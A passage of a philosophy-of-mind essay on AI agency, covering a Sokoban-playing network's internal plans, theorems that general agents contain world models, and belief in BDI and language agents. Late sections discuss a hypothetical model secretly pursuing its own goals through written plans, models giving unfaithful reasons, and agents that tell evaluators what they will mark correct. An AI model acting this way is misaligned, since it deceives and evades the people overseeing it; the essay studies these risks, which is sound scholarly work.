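A probe can find information that the network never uses. Bush and colleagues therefore changed the memory directly, by adding a probe's weights for an answer to the 32 numbers for a square:

$$g' = g + w_k$$

This raises the probe's score for that answer by $w_k \cdot w_k$, which is always positive. If the network uses the same information as the probe, its behaviour should change to match.

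The researchers built 200 levels in which the player could take a short or a long route, and another 200 in which one box had a short and a long route to a target. Without intervention, the network took the short route. The researchers then added "never" to the squares of the short route and an arrow at the start of the long one. They counted an intervention as successful only if the network then solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they made the same changes with random weights.

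| Layer | Player's path changed | Same, random weights | Box's route changed | Same, random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Random changes worked surprisingly often, so the 56.2 per cent in the first layer is fairly weak evidence. The third-layer results are much stronger evidence.

Another experiment used 200 corridor levels that the network could not solve without extra time. In one version, the researchers added a single arrow to the plan, showing the player stepping into the corridor, and left the arrows for the boxes unchanged. When they made this change in the second layer, the network solved many of the levels, even though solving them required pushing the nearest box out of the way instead of onto the target. So a change to the player's part of the plan led to a suitable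 change in the part for the boxes.

### How a blocked route disappears

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, studied the connections as well as the memory of a separately trained network of the same design. Of the 96 numbers the network keeps for each square, they identified 59 that represent routes. Erasing the values of these 59 kept from the previous move reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6 per cent. Erasing the other 37 reduced it by 10.5 per cent, and erasing 37 chosen at random from the 59 reduced it by 41.3 per cent.

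They also criticised the earlier probes for giving weight to numbers that merely correlate with the plan. Their method, which changes the route-carrying numbers directly, more often made the player take a different step. It worked 53.2 per cent of the time for numbers about the player's movements, compared with 20.7 per cent for a probe. For numbers about box movements, the difference was small (86.3 against 82.5 per cent).

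The arrows spread through the network's connections. If one square has a right arrow, some connections strengthen a right arrow on the next square, where the push would take the box. Others extend routes backward from the targets. Weaker connections let a route turn a corner. Walls and other obstacles contribute negative values, which stop the arrows from spreading through them.

Suppose a route takes a box three squares right and then up onto a target, but a wall makes the final push impossible. The negative value at the last square spreads back to the third push, then the second, then the first, and the route fades. If another route is available, it can take over. When two routes compete for the same box, each weakens the other until only the stronger is left. When Taufeeque and colleagues cut the connections responsible for this competition, both routes stayed active.

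A rat learning stored values also passes information back from the end of a route to its start, but it needs repeated trips or replay to do so. The network can do this before the player moves, without changing any of its connections. In this respect, the network is much closer to forward search.

Taufeeque and colleagues describe the connections as part of a learned transition model, since they encode where a push takes a box. But the network doesn't calculate the total reward for each route and pick the route with the highest total. It tends to prefer shorter routes because they join up sooner, and the researchers used this to make it take the longer of two routes.

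### Routes and rewards again

In a test similar to those for rats, Bush and colleagues added a wall to some levels after the network's first move, blocking the planned route. In all five of their examples, the arrows changed to go around the wall. When they removed a wall and opened a shorter route, the arrows changed in three of five examples. The network had learned nothing new in the meantime, so it adjusts to changed means at least some of the time.

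The network's task is easier than the rat's in the maze with switched corridors. The network sees the whole board at every move, including the new wall, while the rat at the junction had to remember what it had found elsewhere. A fairer test would hide part of the board after showing the change.

Devaluation is a more serious problem. If the designers decided after training that a filled target was now worth −1, the network would go on filling targets, because its input doesn't include their value. It estimates future reward, but only the training process uses that estimate. The preference for filled targets is built into the connections that extend routes backward from them. By Dickinson's definition, then, the network has something like the belief that goal-directed action requires, but lacks a separate desire that could change.

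The network's arrows resemble Millikan's pushmi-pullyu representations, because each one both predicts where a box will go and helps send it there. The network still does more than simply react, since it can form a route and drop it before acting on it. But it drops a route only when the route is blocked or another route outcompetes it, never because the route's destination has stopped being a goal.

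This limit comes from the training, and an experimenter could remove it by labeling each target with a number for its worth, which would vary from level to level. If a network trained on some combinations of numbers and layouts then chose well with new combinations, it would have separate, reusable information about means and ends.

### Is it an agent, and does it have reasons?

The philosopher Patrick Butlin has made two claims that bear on this network. The first is that reinforcement learning is enough for minimal agency, the most basic kind. *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* (Butlin 2022) starts from Fred Dretske's view that a system acts when it has learned to respond to an internal state because that state correlates with some feature of the world. For example, a bird learns to peck when its visual system is in the state that correlates with red pellets.

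Butlin objects that this is too broad. AlexNet, a program that learned to label photographs, produces the label "panda" because one of its internal states correlates with pictures of pandas. It performs a function, as a heart does, but it doesn't pursue a goal. He argues that the difference lies in what a system's learning responds to. AlexNet's training supplies the right label for each photograph, and AlexNet's answer doesn't affect which photograph comes next. A reinforcement learner gets only a reward and a new situation, which depends partly on what it just did. To do well, it must learn to take actions that earn no immediate reward but make later rewards possible. For Butlin, a system is an agent if its outputs come from a learning process sensitive to this instrumental value.

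On this account, the Sokoban network clearly qualifies. It learned to push a box away from the entrance to a corridor, which earns no reward by itself, because doing so makes later rewarded moves possible. The network no longer learns, but that doesn't matter because its moves still result from the right kind of learning history.

A program that had only stored values would also meet the standard set by Butlin's first claim, but the second claim sets a higher one. Butlin (2023), in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, holds that systems which search forward with a model of their environment are capable of something we may reasonably call action for reasons. The Sokoban network does not meet this standard if we classify systems by how they were trained, because its training was model-free. If we classify them by what they compute, it meets the standard at least partly. It has some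 of a transition model, it uses that model to extend routes, and what it finds changes what it does. The model is incomplete and the search also runs backward, but it is hard to see why either should disqualify the network. People often plan backward from a goal, as in Aristotle's example of the coat.

The second line seems better drawn by what a system computes, since a reason for a move should help to explain why the system makes it now. Butlin draws the first line by a system's history, which has an odd result. Suppose a second network learns by supervised training to copy the original network's moves, and happens to develop the same arrows and connections. Butlin holds that this copy is not an agent, because its own learning was never sensitive to instrumental value. Yet it would form the same routes and drop the same bad ones. A system's history may well matter to whether it has goals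 of its own, but it seems a poor guide to whether it considers several options and settles on one.

*Agency as a functional kind* (2026) proposes a stricter condition for agency, the ability to model the outcomes of one's actions counterfactually. A program that has only stored values would presumably fail. The Sokoban network has a better claim to agency because it represents pushes that it then doesn't make. In *Representation and Agency*, Shea adds that agents characteristically have mechanisms that keep their representations coherent. The network has at least two candidate mechanisms, the competition between routes and the process that redirects one box when two are heading for the same target.

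Some researchers credit model-free agents with a fast, unplanned kind of intentionality, modelled on automatic human thinking. This suits a program that looks up an action for each situation. But a rat that presses a lever from habit would seem to qualify too, and Dickinson and Heyes designed their criteria to exclude such cases. The description is wrong for the Sokoban network, which plans its moves even though its training was model-free. In long corridors, it does better when it has time to compute before moving. "Model-free" describes how a system learned, so we need to examine its internal workings to find out whether it plans.

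### What a defender of inference would miss

The network can recombine its knowledge within Sokoban. Bush and colleagues found that it formed successful plans for levels with five or six boxes, although it had trained only on levels with four. It even connected boxes to targets on boards with no player. Taufeeque and colleagues strengthened the connections that extend routes in their network, which then solved a forty-by-forty level although it had trained on ten-by-ten boards. Each connection works on any square, so the network can assemble routes it has never used.

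But the network can't use that knowledge for anything else. A person who knows how boxes move could also use one to trap an opponent, or keep a particular target empty if someone asked. The network can't take on such goals. Its planning is confined to one of Hurley's islands, and a smaller one than that of 84J, the monkey with the coconuts, who presumably wants more than one thing.

Whether the network represents negation is less clear. Its memory marks squares that no box will leave again, and a negative value can cancel a route. When the network removes a route's first push because the last push is impossible, the effect is much like an inference: the route works only if the last push is possible, it isn't possible, so the route doesn't work. But the "if" exists only in the network's connections, which apply it only to pushes. Nor have the researchers found anything that represents "one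 of these two boxes must go to that target" without showing which. When both boxes have arrows leading there, the map shows two conflicting routes, and the network has to drop one.

The map can represent the order of some pushes. Two boxes sometimes have to cross the same square in different directions, and a single arrow per square couldn't show both. Taufeeque and colleagues found that the network stores the later push in a separate set of numbers until the first box has passed. This solves one problem in one game, but it isn't a general way to represent "before" and "after".

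The network also has no apparent way to assess its reasons. It can drop a route because a wall blocks it, but it has never had to check whether the wall is really there, since the board it receives is always accurate. The chimpanzees that switched boxes after seeing a stone had to revise how much weight to give an earlier rattle as evidence. One could give the network a similar problem by training it on boards where some walls are fake, and revealing a fake only after the network has planned a way around it. If the network then returned to the old route, it would have responded to an undermining defeater. But like the chimpanzees, it could do this by tracking walls and signs of fakes, without representing that its own plan might rest on a mistake.

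## Proofs that a general agent must hold a world model

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, ask whether an agent needs a world model for flexible, goal-directed behaviour or whether model-free learning is enough. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that an agent doesn't need to store a description of the world, because it can keep checking its surroundings and use the world as its own best model. The Sokoban network developed part of a model even though it was trained without one, but it is a single example from one game. Richens and colleagues proved that any agent that is good enough at a wide enough range of goals must have a world model, however it was built or trained.

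### What the theorem assumes

Imagine a maintenance robot in a factory. Its world has various states, such as "beside the machine, with the machine off", and each action leads from one state to another with some probability. The theorem assumes the following about this world:

- It has finitely many states, and the robot has at least two actions.
- The next state depends only on the present state and the action, and the probabilities never change.
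- Some series of actions can take the robot from any state to any other.
- The robot always sees exactly which state the world is in.

A goal is a series of steps to complete in order. Each step requires a certain state or action now, next or eventually. A goal can also include alternatives, such as either repairing a machine in several steps or finding an engineer and alerting her. The depth of a goal, $n$, is the number of steps in its longest alternative.

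The robot receives a goal and the history so far, and picks an action without any randomness. It must be competent, though not necessarily perfect, at *every* goal up to some depth greater than 1. If the best possible agent would achieve a goal with probability $P^*$, the robot must achieve it with probability at least $(1-\delta)P^*$. The number $\delta$ limits its failure rate, or regret. With $\delta$ at 0.25, the robot must succeed at least 60 per cent of the time wherever the best agent would succeed 80 per cent of the time.

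Richens and colleagues proved that the choices of any such agent determine an estimate, with limited error, of every transition probability in its world. They call such a set of estimates a world model.

### The point where the robot switches

Suppose that pressing a machine's start button works with probability 0.7. The robot has to press it ten times, going back to the stopped machine before each attempt. It can aim for at most $k$ starts or for more than $k$, and it commits to one of these goals with its first action, say by raising its left or right arm. After that, it can only keep pressing, so the first action is the only choice that affects its chance of success.

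The chance of exactly $r$ starts is $\binom{10}{r}\,0.7^{r}\,0.3^{10-r}$. Adding these up gives the chance of success for each commitment:

| $k$ | At most $k$ starts | More than $k$ starts | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.15 | 0.85 | More than 5 |
| 6 | 0.35 | 0.65 | More than 6 |
| 7 | 0.62 | 0.38 | At most 7 |
| 8 | 0.85 | 0.15 | At most 8 |

An observer who doesn't know how reliable the button is can offer the robot each version of the choice and watch which arm it raises. A perfect robot switches arms at $k = 7$. Dividing 7 by the ten attempts gives an estimate of 0.7.

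The estimate is exactly right partly by luck. A perfect robot would switch at the same point if the true probability were anywhere from about 0.65 to 0.74, so ten attempts can't distinguish these values. With $\delta$ at 0.5, an imperfect robot could switch at 6, 7 or 8 and still be competent enough, so the estimate could be 0.6, 0.7 or 0.8.

If $p$ is the true probability and $\hat{p}$ the estimate, the theorem limits the error to

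$$|\hat{p} - p| \le \sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

Each attempt takes two steps (pressing the button, then getting the required result), and the commitment takes one more, so ten attempts make a goal of depth 21. For a perfect robot, the error is at most 0.145 with ten attempts and 0.046 with a hundred. A robot with $\delta$ at 0.9 need only achieve a tenth of the best possible success rate, and its error with a hundred attempts is also at most 0.145. So even an agent that usually fails must have accurate information about its world if it achieves even a small fraction of the best possible success rate on very long goals.

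Rare events are an exception. If the button worked once in a hundred presses, the limit at depth 21 would be about 0.03, three times the true probability. A robot could treat such an event as impossible without breaking any of the assumptions.

Richens and colleagues also show that none of this holds for agents that care only about the next step. Suppose the robot cares only whether the machine will be running a moment from now. It has to know that pressing the button is at least as good as any other action, but not whether pressing works 70 per cent of the time or 7 per cent. Any choice an optimal agent of this kind makes would also be optimal in a world where every action had the same effects, and in that world the probability that pressing works could be anything from 0 to 1. So nobody can work out even a rough transition probability from the agent's choices.

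### How general the agent must be

The theorem covers only agents that can take on many different goals. It doesn't cover a rat with a lever-pressing habit, or the Sokoban network, since the network can't take on any new goal.

Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, find the goals in the theorem unnatural and ask what one can learn from an agent with a single reward function. They prove that if every possible world is equally likely beforehand, learning which policy is optimal provides exactly $N \log_2 m$ bits of information about a world with $N$ states and $m$ actions. For 20 states and 5 actions, that is about 46 bits, which is also the size of a list that names one action for each state. A full description of the world would need 1,900 separate probabilities. A list of well-adapted habits therefore carries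 information about the world, but we would hardly say that it deliberates.

Competence at every goal is also a strong assumption. In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) study suboptimal agents that choose only by their current state and goal. They prove that, for any failure rate below 100%, such an agent will exceed that rate on some goal if the goals can be deep enough. They therefore test one transition at a time, by having the agent choose between exactly $r$ successes and exactly $r + 1$. In the example, a perfect robot again switches at 7, and their formula gives an estimate of 7.5/11, or 0.68, with an error of at most 0.05. A robot could pass this test for the start button and fail it for the factory lift.

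Richens and colleagues tried a simpler version of their method on simulated agents in a random world with 20 states and 5 actions. For goals of up to 600 steps, the estimates were off by 0.155 on average for agents that had explored for 500 steps, and by 0.031 for agents that had explored for 10,000. The method worked even though every agent failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumptions. But each agent had learned an explicit model and planned with it, so the experiment shows only that an observer can recover such a model from an agent's choices. It doesn't show that model-free agents acquire one.

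The assumption that the world never changes also matters, because flexible behaviour includes adjusting to new means as well as new goals. The theorem concerns the kind of flexibility a rat needs when it stops liking its food pellets and so has a new goal in the same world. If an experimenter instead switches the rat's corridors, the rat has the same goal in a changed world. That case is closer to an earlier theorem by Richens and Everitt (2024), who proved that agents that adapt to a large enough set of changes in their environment must have learned a *causal* model.

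The second kind of flexibility requires more knowledge. Suppose a warning lamp comes on whenever the machine is hot. In a stable world, the robot can plan well by predicting the lamp and the heat together, without knowing which causes which. If someone unplugs the lamp, the robot needs to know the direction of causation to keep planning well.

### Randomness and hidden states

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) drops two of the original assumptions: that the agent never chooses at random and that it always sees the true state of the world.

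If the robot's first action is random, the observer looks for the value of $k$ at which the robot becomes more likely to raise one arm than the other. This requires $\delta$ to be below one half, because a robot that chose an arm by tossing a fair coin would achieve at least half the best possible success rate on each of these goals, and the observer would learn nothing about the button from its choices. The guarantee is also weaker, since the limit on the error for ten attempts and a robot with no regret rises from 0.145 to about 0.32.

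Cifuentes also shows that simpler goals are enough for agents that don't choose at random. Suppose the robot can aim either to start the machine several times in a row or to fail once. The chance of three starts in a row is 0.34 and the chance of a single failure is 0.3, so a perfect robot should aim for three starts. The chance of four in a row is only 0.24, so if the choice is between four starts and one failure, it should aim for the failure. We can infer from these two choices that the button's reliability is between 0.68 and 0.72.

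The result about hidden states is stranger. Suppose the robot's camera breaks and every state looks the same. If the robot acts at random, it will eventually press the button ten times, and since delay isn't penalised, this method is as good as any. Only its first action requires judgement. Cifuentes points out that these goals concern the real state of the machine, not what the robot observes, so the robot could achieve one without knowing it had done so. If the goals concerned only its observations, a robot to which everything looked the same could act optimally while knowing nothing about the world.

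So the blind robot's first action must reflect how reliable the button is, but the robot doesn't have to keep track of where it is. Chrysippus' dog, however, has to combine what it found at two paths to decide about a third. A theorem that applied to the dog would have to show that an agent needs a memory.

### Bets that require a memory

In *What Capable Agents Must Know*, Nayebi (2026) proves a result of this kind. The result is one of several "selection theorems", which show that if a process selects agents for a certain kind of success, those agents must have a certain property. Nayebi's agents may choose at random and see only part of the world, and their regret has to be low only on average over a set of tests.

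In each test, the agent bets on whether a certain result will follow a certain series of actions. Suppose the result has probability 0.7. Always betting that it will happen wins 70 per cent of the time. An agent that makes the wrong bet one time in ten wins 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 66 per cent of the time, a regret of about 0.06. In general, if $w$ is the share of wrong bets and $m$ is the distance of the probability from one half, then

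$$\delta = w \cdot \frac{4m}{1+2m}$$

An agent with low average regret must therefore make few wrong bets on tests where one result is much likelier than the other.

To see why this requires memory, suppose the factory has two machines that look exactly alike. One starts 90 per cent of the time and the other 10 per cent, and the robot can tell them apart only by remembering which corridor it came down. If its memory doesn't distinguish the two corridors, it must bet the same way at both. If it visits them equally often, it wins half its bets when it could have won 90 per cent, a regret of 0.44. If its regret is lower than that, its memory must distinguish the corridors.

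Nayebi calls such memory belief-like because engineers use "belief state" for probabilities over the hidden states of the world, calculated from past observations. But in the proof, a memory is any function of the agent's history that its choices depend on. Nayebi proves that if two agents succeed at the same tests, and neither remembers more than it needs, their memories must be the same except for how they are labelled. For example, one agent could store the sentence "this is the faulty machine" where the other sets a switch to 1.

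Simple bets also reveal only which result is likelier, because an agent bets the same way whether the probability is 0.6 or 0.9. To recover the number, Nayebi lets the agent choose between betting on the result and entering a lottery with a known chance of winning. If the robot prefers the start button to lotteries with chances of 0.05, 0.15 and so on up to 0.65, but not to one with a chance of 0.75, the estimate is 0.7. Comparing the bet with known chances reveals the probability even for a single press, so the agent doesn't need to make long plans.

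An observer who can recover every transition probability still can't answer some questions about what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. Suppose the robot presses the button and the machine doesn't start. Nayebi proves that the transition probabilities don't generally determine whether the machine would have started if the robot had pulled the lever instead, because they don't specify how the results of different actions on the *same* occasion are connected.

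### A model that nobody stored

These proofs show that an observer can work out a predictive model from an agent's choices, but not that the agent stores the model, consults it or draws inferences from it. Richens and colleagues note this limit of their own theorem, and Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, makes a similar point about the theorem from 2024.

A lookup table shows how wide this gap is. In a world with 20 states and 5 actions, there are 20 × 5 × 20 = 2,000 transitions to test. With ten values of $k$ for each, the table needs 20,000 entries for first actions, plus 400 for the next action on the way from any state to any other. An agent that looked up every action in this table could make the best choice on all the goals the proof uses, and an observer could recover the 0.7 from its choices. But the table would have no entry for how reliable the button is. Someone must have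 used that information to fill in the table, yet the agent never considers what would happen if it pressed the button.

The theorem as stated requires competence at all goals up to a certain depth, not just the ones in the proof. The number of such goals grows so fast with depth that a table covering them all would soon be too large to store, so a real agent would need a more compact method. An obvious one is to store the reliability of each button once and use it for every goal. Limited storage is therefore a good reason to expect general agents to store something like a world model, but the theorem itself doesn't prove that they do.

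In *What Does It Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) define a world model by what is inside a network. A program could predict every board position in tic-tac-toe from a table of move sequences, but they think it would be unhelpful to say that this program has a model of the game. On their definition, a network has a world model only if a simple function can read the state of the world from the network's internal activity and no equally simple function can read it straight from the input. They leave the effects of actions for later work, so their definition doesn't cover the information that an agent needs to plan.

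One could test whether an agent uses a stored model by changing the number it stores for the button and seeing whether its choices change for every goal that involves the button. Richens and colleagues warn that such tests risk circular reasoning, because expecting the agent to adapt sensibly to the change assumes that it has a causal model. This worry is weaker if the experimenter finds that the choices change together rather than assuming they will.

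Even an agent that passed this test need not store anything like a sentence, since forward search can work with a grid of numbers.

### Belief as a role in action

The strongest reply in defence of belief is that looking for something stored is a mistake. Suppose a human mechanic believes that the machine starts about seven times in ten. She would accept some bets on it and refuse others, allow time for a few failed attempts, and fetch an engineer if she needed it to start first time. If believing something is just being disposed to act in these ways, whatever happens in the believer's head, then the robot believes it too, and the experimenter who finds the point where it switches has measured its belief. Levine takes a related approach, starting from Dennett's proposal to treat a system as having beliefs and goals when this helps us predict it, and asks for definitions precise enough to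 measure both.

The theorem makes this reply stronger than it was for Dennett's chess program, whose "thought" about its queen summarized a single habit of play. The robot's estimate of 0.7 explains its choices under many different goals, including conflicting ones. This is part of what inferential promiscuity requires.

False beliefs are a harder case for this reply. Suppose someone repairs the machine overnight, so that it now starts 95 per cent of the time, but the robot goes on choosing as if it started 70 per cent of the time. When $k$ is 7, the robot still aims for at most seven starts, and succeeds about once in a hundred tries. We would naturally say that it has a false belief, but it is now too incompetent for the theorem to apply, so the theorem implies nothing about what it contains.

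Richens and colleagues describe a variant that covers this case by measuring the robot's competence against its own model instead of the real world. The same method then recovers the model the robot acts on, accurate or not. But this variant assumes that the robot has a model, so it can't show that the robot needs one. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) takes another approach to mistaken agents by decoding an agent's internal map and checking whether its actions make sense given that map.

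Beliefs also have a role in inference. If the mechanic learns that the machine in the next room is the same model, she will expect it to start about seven times in ten too. The goals in the proofs test each transition separately, so a robot can make the best choice every time without connecting the two machines. One could test for this connection by repairing the first machine, letting the robot discover the repair, and seeing whether it changes its bets on a second machine that it knows has had the same repair. Someone who defines belief purely by its role in action can credit the robot with beliefs before running this test. But the propositional view also requires inference, and neither the theorem nor its extensions show that the robot infers anything.

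### An older debate about goals

*Goal-directed = Model-based RL?*, a post on an AI safety research forum, raised a similar question before these proofs. The post cites a standard reinforcement learning textbook that compares model-based learning to goal-directed behaviour and model-free learning to habit. It connects this comparison with an example by the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah, in which two programs play identical games of tic-tac-toe. One searches through possible moves using the rules, and the other looks up its moves in a giant table. Intuitively, only the first program is pursuing a goal.

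A commenter replied that powerful model-free systems, such as the StarCraft-playing program AlphaStar, also seem fairly goal-directed, and that goal-directedness comes in degrees. The commenter's example was a program that gets out of simple mazes by following the right-hand wall, which seems to have a goal even though it is hard to find a model in it. The post's author answered that a program that had *learned* this rule would presumably have inferred it from a model of what mazes are.

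The proofs partly support both sides. If an agent is general enough, an observer can use its choices to recover information about what its actions lead to, even if its training was model-free. The maze program has only one goal, so it isn't a counterexample to the theorem. Nobody can ask it to visit a particular room before leaving, or to choose between a short route with a door that often sticks and a long route that is always open. A program that handled all such requests well would need information about the rooms and doors, though it might still act on that information without comparing two routes.

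## Language models that work from written goals

The factory robot could choose well without storing any sentences about its machine. Other programs store their beliefs and goals as explicit statements, and designers built some of them to deliberate much as the propositional view describes. If deliberation requires inference over such statements, these programs should be among the clearest artificial cases of it.

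### A program made of attitudes

Michael Bratman, the philosopher who argued that people need plans as well as beliefs and desires, also proposed a design for software with several colleagues. Engineers call it belief-desire-intention, or BDI. The program's beliefs are what it takes to be true, its desires are states of the world that it would like to bring about, and its intentions are the desires it has decided to pursue. Agiollo and Omicini (2025), in *Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents*, describe the cycle that such a program repeats. Suppose it manages a café and wants to hold a party:

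1. *Sensing.* The program learns from a sensor that it is raining on the terrace.
2. *Belief revision.* It compares this news with what it already believes and removes any conflict, so it gives up its belief that the terrace is dry.
3. *Option generation.* From its beliefs and its existing intentions, it produces some desires: a party on the terrace, a party indoors, and closing early.
4. *Filtering.* It drops the terrace party, which the rain has made unrealistic. Desires may conflict with one another but intentions may not, so it also has to choose between the indoor party and closing early. It adopts the indoor party.
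5. *Action.* It selects a plan for the indoor party and carries out the steps.

The last step of this process involves surprisingly little inference over propositional attitudes, although the whole process looks like such inference. In most BDI programs, the plans are fixed series of actions that a programmer wrote in advance. If the party plan is to email the guests and the email system is down, the program needs another stored plan. It can't work out that a poster in the window would also reach the guests, even if it believes that they all walk past every day. So a typical BDI program reasons about what to believe and which desires to pursue, then largely looks up how to achieve them.

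### The party planner

In 2023 Joon Sung Park and colleagues built a simulated town called Smallville and filled it with language agents. Each agent relies on a language model, a neural network that takes in text and computes how likely each possible next word is. The network can write by adding a likely word to the text and repeating the calculation. The network itself keeps no record of the agent's past actions, so the agent's program stores one in ordinary English.

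Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *AI Wellbeing*, describe an agent that starts with a written backstory covering its job, relationships and goals. Its observations arrive as sentences, which the program adds to a file called the memory stream. The file soon grows too long to use all at once, so the language model scores the memories for importance and picks out the relevant ones. The model also draws general conclusions from them, which go into the same file. Every day, the program gives the model the agent's goals and selected memories, and the model writes a plan. The agent follows the plan until something happens that prompts a revision.

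One agent's backstory included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. It invited other residents, asked what they would like to do there, and included their answers in its plans.

Agiollo and Omicini point out that text of this kind maps easily onto the beliefs of a BDI program. But a BDI program removes an old belief that conflicts with a new one, whereas a memory stream can hold both "the café is free on Friday" and "the café is closed on Friday", leaving the language model to detect the conflict. However, the model writes its own plans, so it could suggest a poster if the email system were down.

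### Whether the sentences are beliefs and desires

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that these agents have beliefs and desires on most leading theories, and that they may therefore have wellbeing. The best candidate for an agent's belief that the café is free is a sentence to that effect in its memory stream. The best candidate for its desire to hold a party is a sentence to the effect that it wants to hold one.

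Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini begin with dispositional theories, which define attitudes by what an agent tends to do. On Robert Stalnaker's version, wanting a party means being disposed to act in ways that would tend to bring it about if the agent's beliefs were true. The planner's invitations fit this definition well, but so do the choices of much simpler systems. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini accept that on some of these theories an ordinary reinforcement learner has beliefs too.

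According to interpretationists such as Davidson and Dennett, an agent has whatever beliefs and desires make rational sense of its behaviour. Without the goal of a party, it would be hard to explain how the planner's many conversations were related. Davidson argued that Malcolm's dog had no beliefs because it had no language, but that objection doesn't apply to an agent that does everything in English.

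Representational theories also require something inside the agent that carries the content. In Fodor's version, these states must be capable of being true or false, they must have effects, and the usual generalisations about beliefs and desires must be largely true of them. The sentence "the café is free on Friday" can be false, and its presence in the file changes what the agent does. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini conclude that the agents have a language of thought and that it is English.

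A few theories give a different answer. Eric Schwitzgebel holds that believing something includes being disposed to have certain conscious experiences, so an agent without experiences would be a borderline believer at best. On Carruthers's account, the planner wants a party only if something in it amounts to pleasure at the thought of one. According to Millière and Buckner's *The Philosophy of Language Models* (2026), Butlin thinks desires require a coherent set of goals acquired through learning. On that view, a goal that a designer typed into a backstory would not count as a desire.

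Fodor's theory matters most here among those that favour the agents, because the planner's sentences clearly have the reusable parts that the propositional view requires. His third condition is harder to meet than the other two. Someone who believes that the café is free on Friday and that the party needs a free room will usually conclude that the café would do. The memory stream can store both premises, but only the network can draw the conclusion, and nobody wrote the network's workings in English.

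### When the sentence and the choice come apart

The planner's file might contain the goal "hold a party" while its network pursues something else. In *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini imagine a future model that has developed its own goals and writes party plans that secretly promote them. They think this would be difficult. Nobody tells the model that its answers control an agent, so it has no reason to mislead. Its weights (the numbers that determine how it responds) also stay the same while the agent runs, so to pursue a long plan it would have to leave notes in the memory stream, where people could read them.

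The first of these replies is out of date, because companies now train models to work as agents. The second answers a worry about a secret plan with many stages, but not one about a steady bias. A model that slightly favours noisy venues will favour them every time the program prompts it for a plan, even without notes.

A 2026 experiment found a bias of this sort. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* tested GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small OpenAI model, on grids written out as text, where it had to reach a goal square one move at a time. In some grids a locked door blocked the way, and the model always fetched the key and got through. The researchers then removed the door, which made the key useless. The model still reached the goal in 98.9 per cent of attempts, but it picked up the key in 17 per cent, and three quarters of its mistaken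 moves were towards the key.

In another version, two equally short paths led to the goal, and one had a useless key on it. The model collected the key 67.3 per cent of the time, and reached the goal slightly less often than in the same grid without a key (71.4 against 75.5 per cent). The instructions explained what keys were for. The researchers suspect that the model had learned to associate keys with progress by training on text about games. So the written goal explains most of what the model did, but this association, which was not in the instructions, probably explains some of the rest.

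A second worry is that a model may write down reasons that did not determine its answer. Turpin and colleagues found in 2023 that two models produced arguments for whichever answer the question hinted at, without mentioning the hint. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini reply that nobody would give a language agent such loaded questions, and that a newer model, GPT-4, did not make the mistake when they tried it. But an agent like the party planner collects other people's opinions all day. If a neighbour says "I'd go for the café, but what do you think?", the agent stores that hint in its memory stream.

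In the philosophical version of the objection, the agent is like a puppet. We don't credit a marionette with beliefs, however lifelike it is, because the puppeteer's own beliefs and desires about its movements explain everything it does. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini accept this as a general condition on having a mind, and use it to deny that characters in novels have beliefs. If the language model has beliefs and desires of its own, the party planner may be its puppet. They answer that the case for attitudes is much weaker for the bare model than for the whole agent, and that if the model does have them, an artificial system still has attitudes. This answer is enough for their purposes, but how the planner deliberates depends greatly on whether the beliefs that explain its choices are in the file or in the network.

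### Reading attitudes from the network

In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove that no training based only on feedback about behaviour can guarantee an honest agent, even if all the feedback is correct. A model trained this way may therefore not answer honestly when asked what it believes. In their example, developers train a program to answer questions about the weather, but they have no measurements of sunshine and can check only its answers about temperature. A program that reports what it believes and one that says whatever its evaluators would mark as correct could give the same answers throughout training and differ only in their answers about sunshine.

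Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, proposes looking inside AI systems to identify their propositional attitudes, such as beliefs and desires. Researchers can already find activity in a network that corresponds to concepts, such as cats or the Golden Gate Bridge. Chalmers argues that they also need to know how the concepts are combined. If the concepts of killing and of humans are both active, the system might be representing an instruction to kill humans or an instruction not to. Researchers also need to identify the system's attitude to a proposition, because a system that believes a war has started is very different from one that wants a war. Ideally, a second program would record these attitudes in what Chalmers calls a thought log. For a chess program, the log might list the goal of winning, a judgement with 80 per cent confidence that a certain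 queen move would win, and then the goal of making that move.

The project has a precedent in the work of the philosopher David Lewis. In 1974 he imagined knowing every physical fact about a man called Karl and asked how one could work out Karl's beliefs and desires from those facts. Nobody has all the physical facts about a person, but researchers have nearly all the relevant facts about a neural network. However, they have no agreed theory of how such facts determine what a state represents. Most theories appeal to the information a state carries, to how the system uses that state, or to both.

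Chalmers names several other obstacles. An agent that believes the café is free arguably also believes that the café is free or the moon is cheese, and so on without end, so a log would have to leave out most beliefs. Many beliefs are also inactive at any given moment. A network would store these in its weights, while its current judgements would appear in its activity.

Existing methods also identify something less than a belief. In one experiment, Meng and colleagues disrupted a model's processing of the words "The Eiffel Tower" until it no longer said that the tower was in Paris. They then restored the original activity piece by piece to see which part made the model say "Paris" again. By altering that part of the network, researchers can make a model say that the tower is in Rome and advise tourists to fly there to see it. This shows some of the flexibility one expects of a belief, but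 when the input begins "Rome has a tower called", the altered model does not continue with "the Eiffel Tower". The method also works on only one fact at a time, and so far only on beliefs, not goals.

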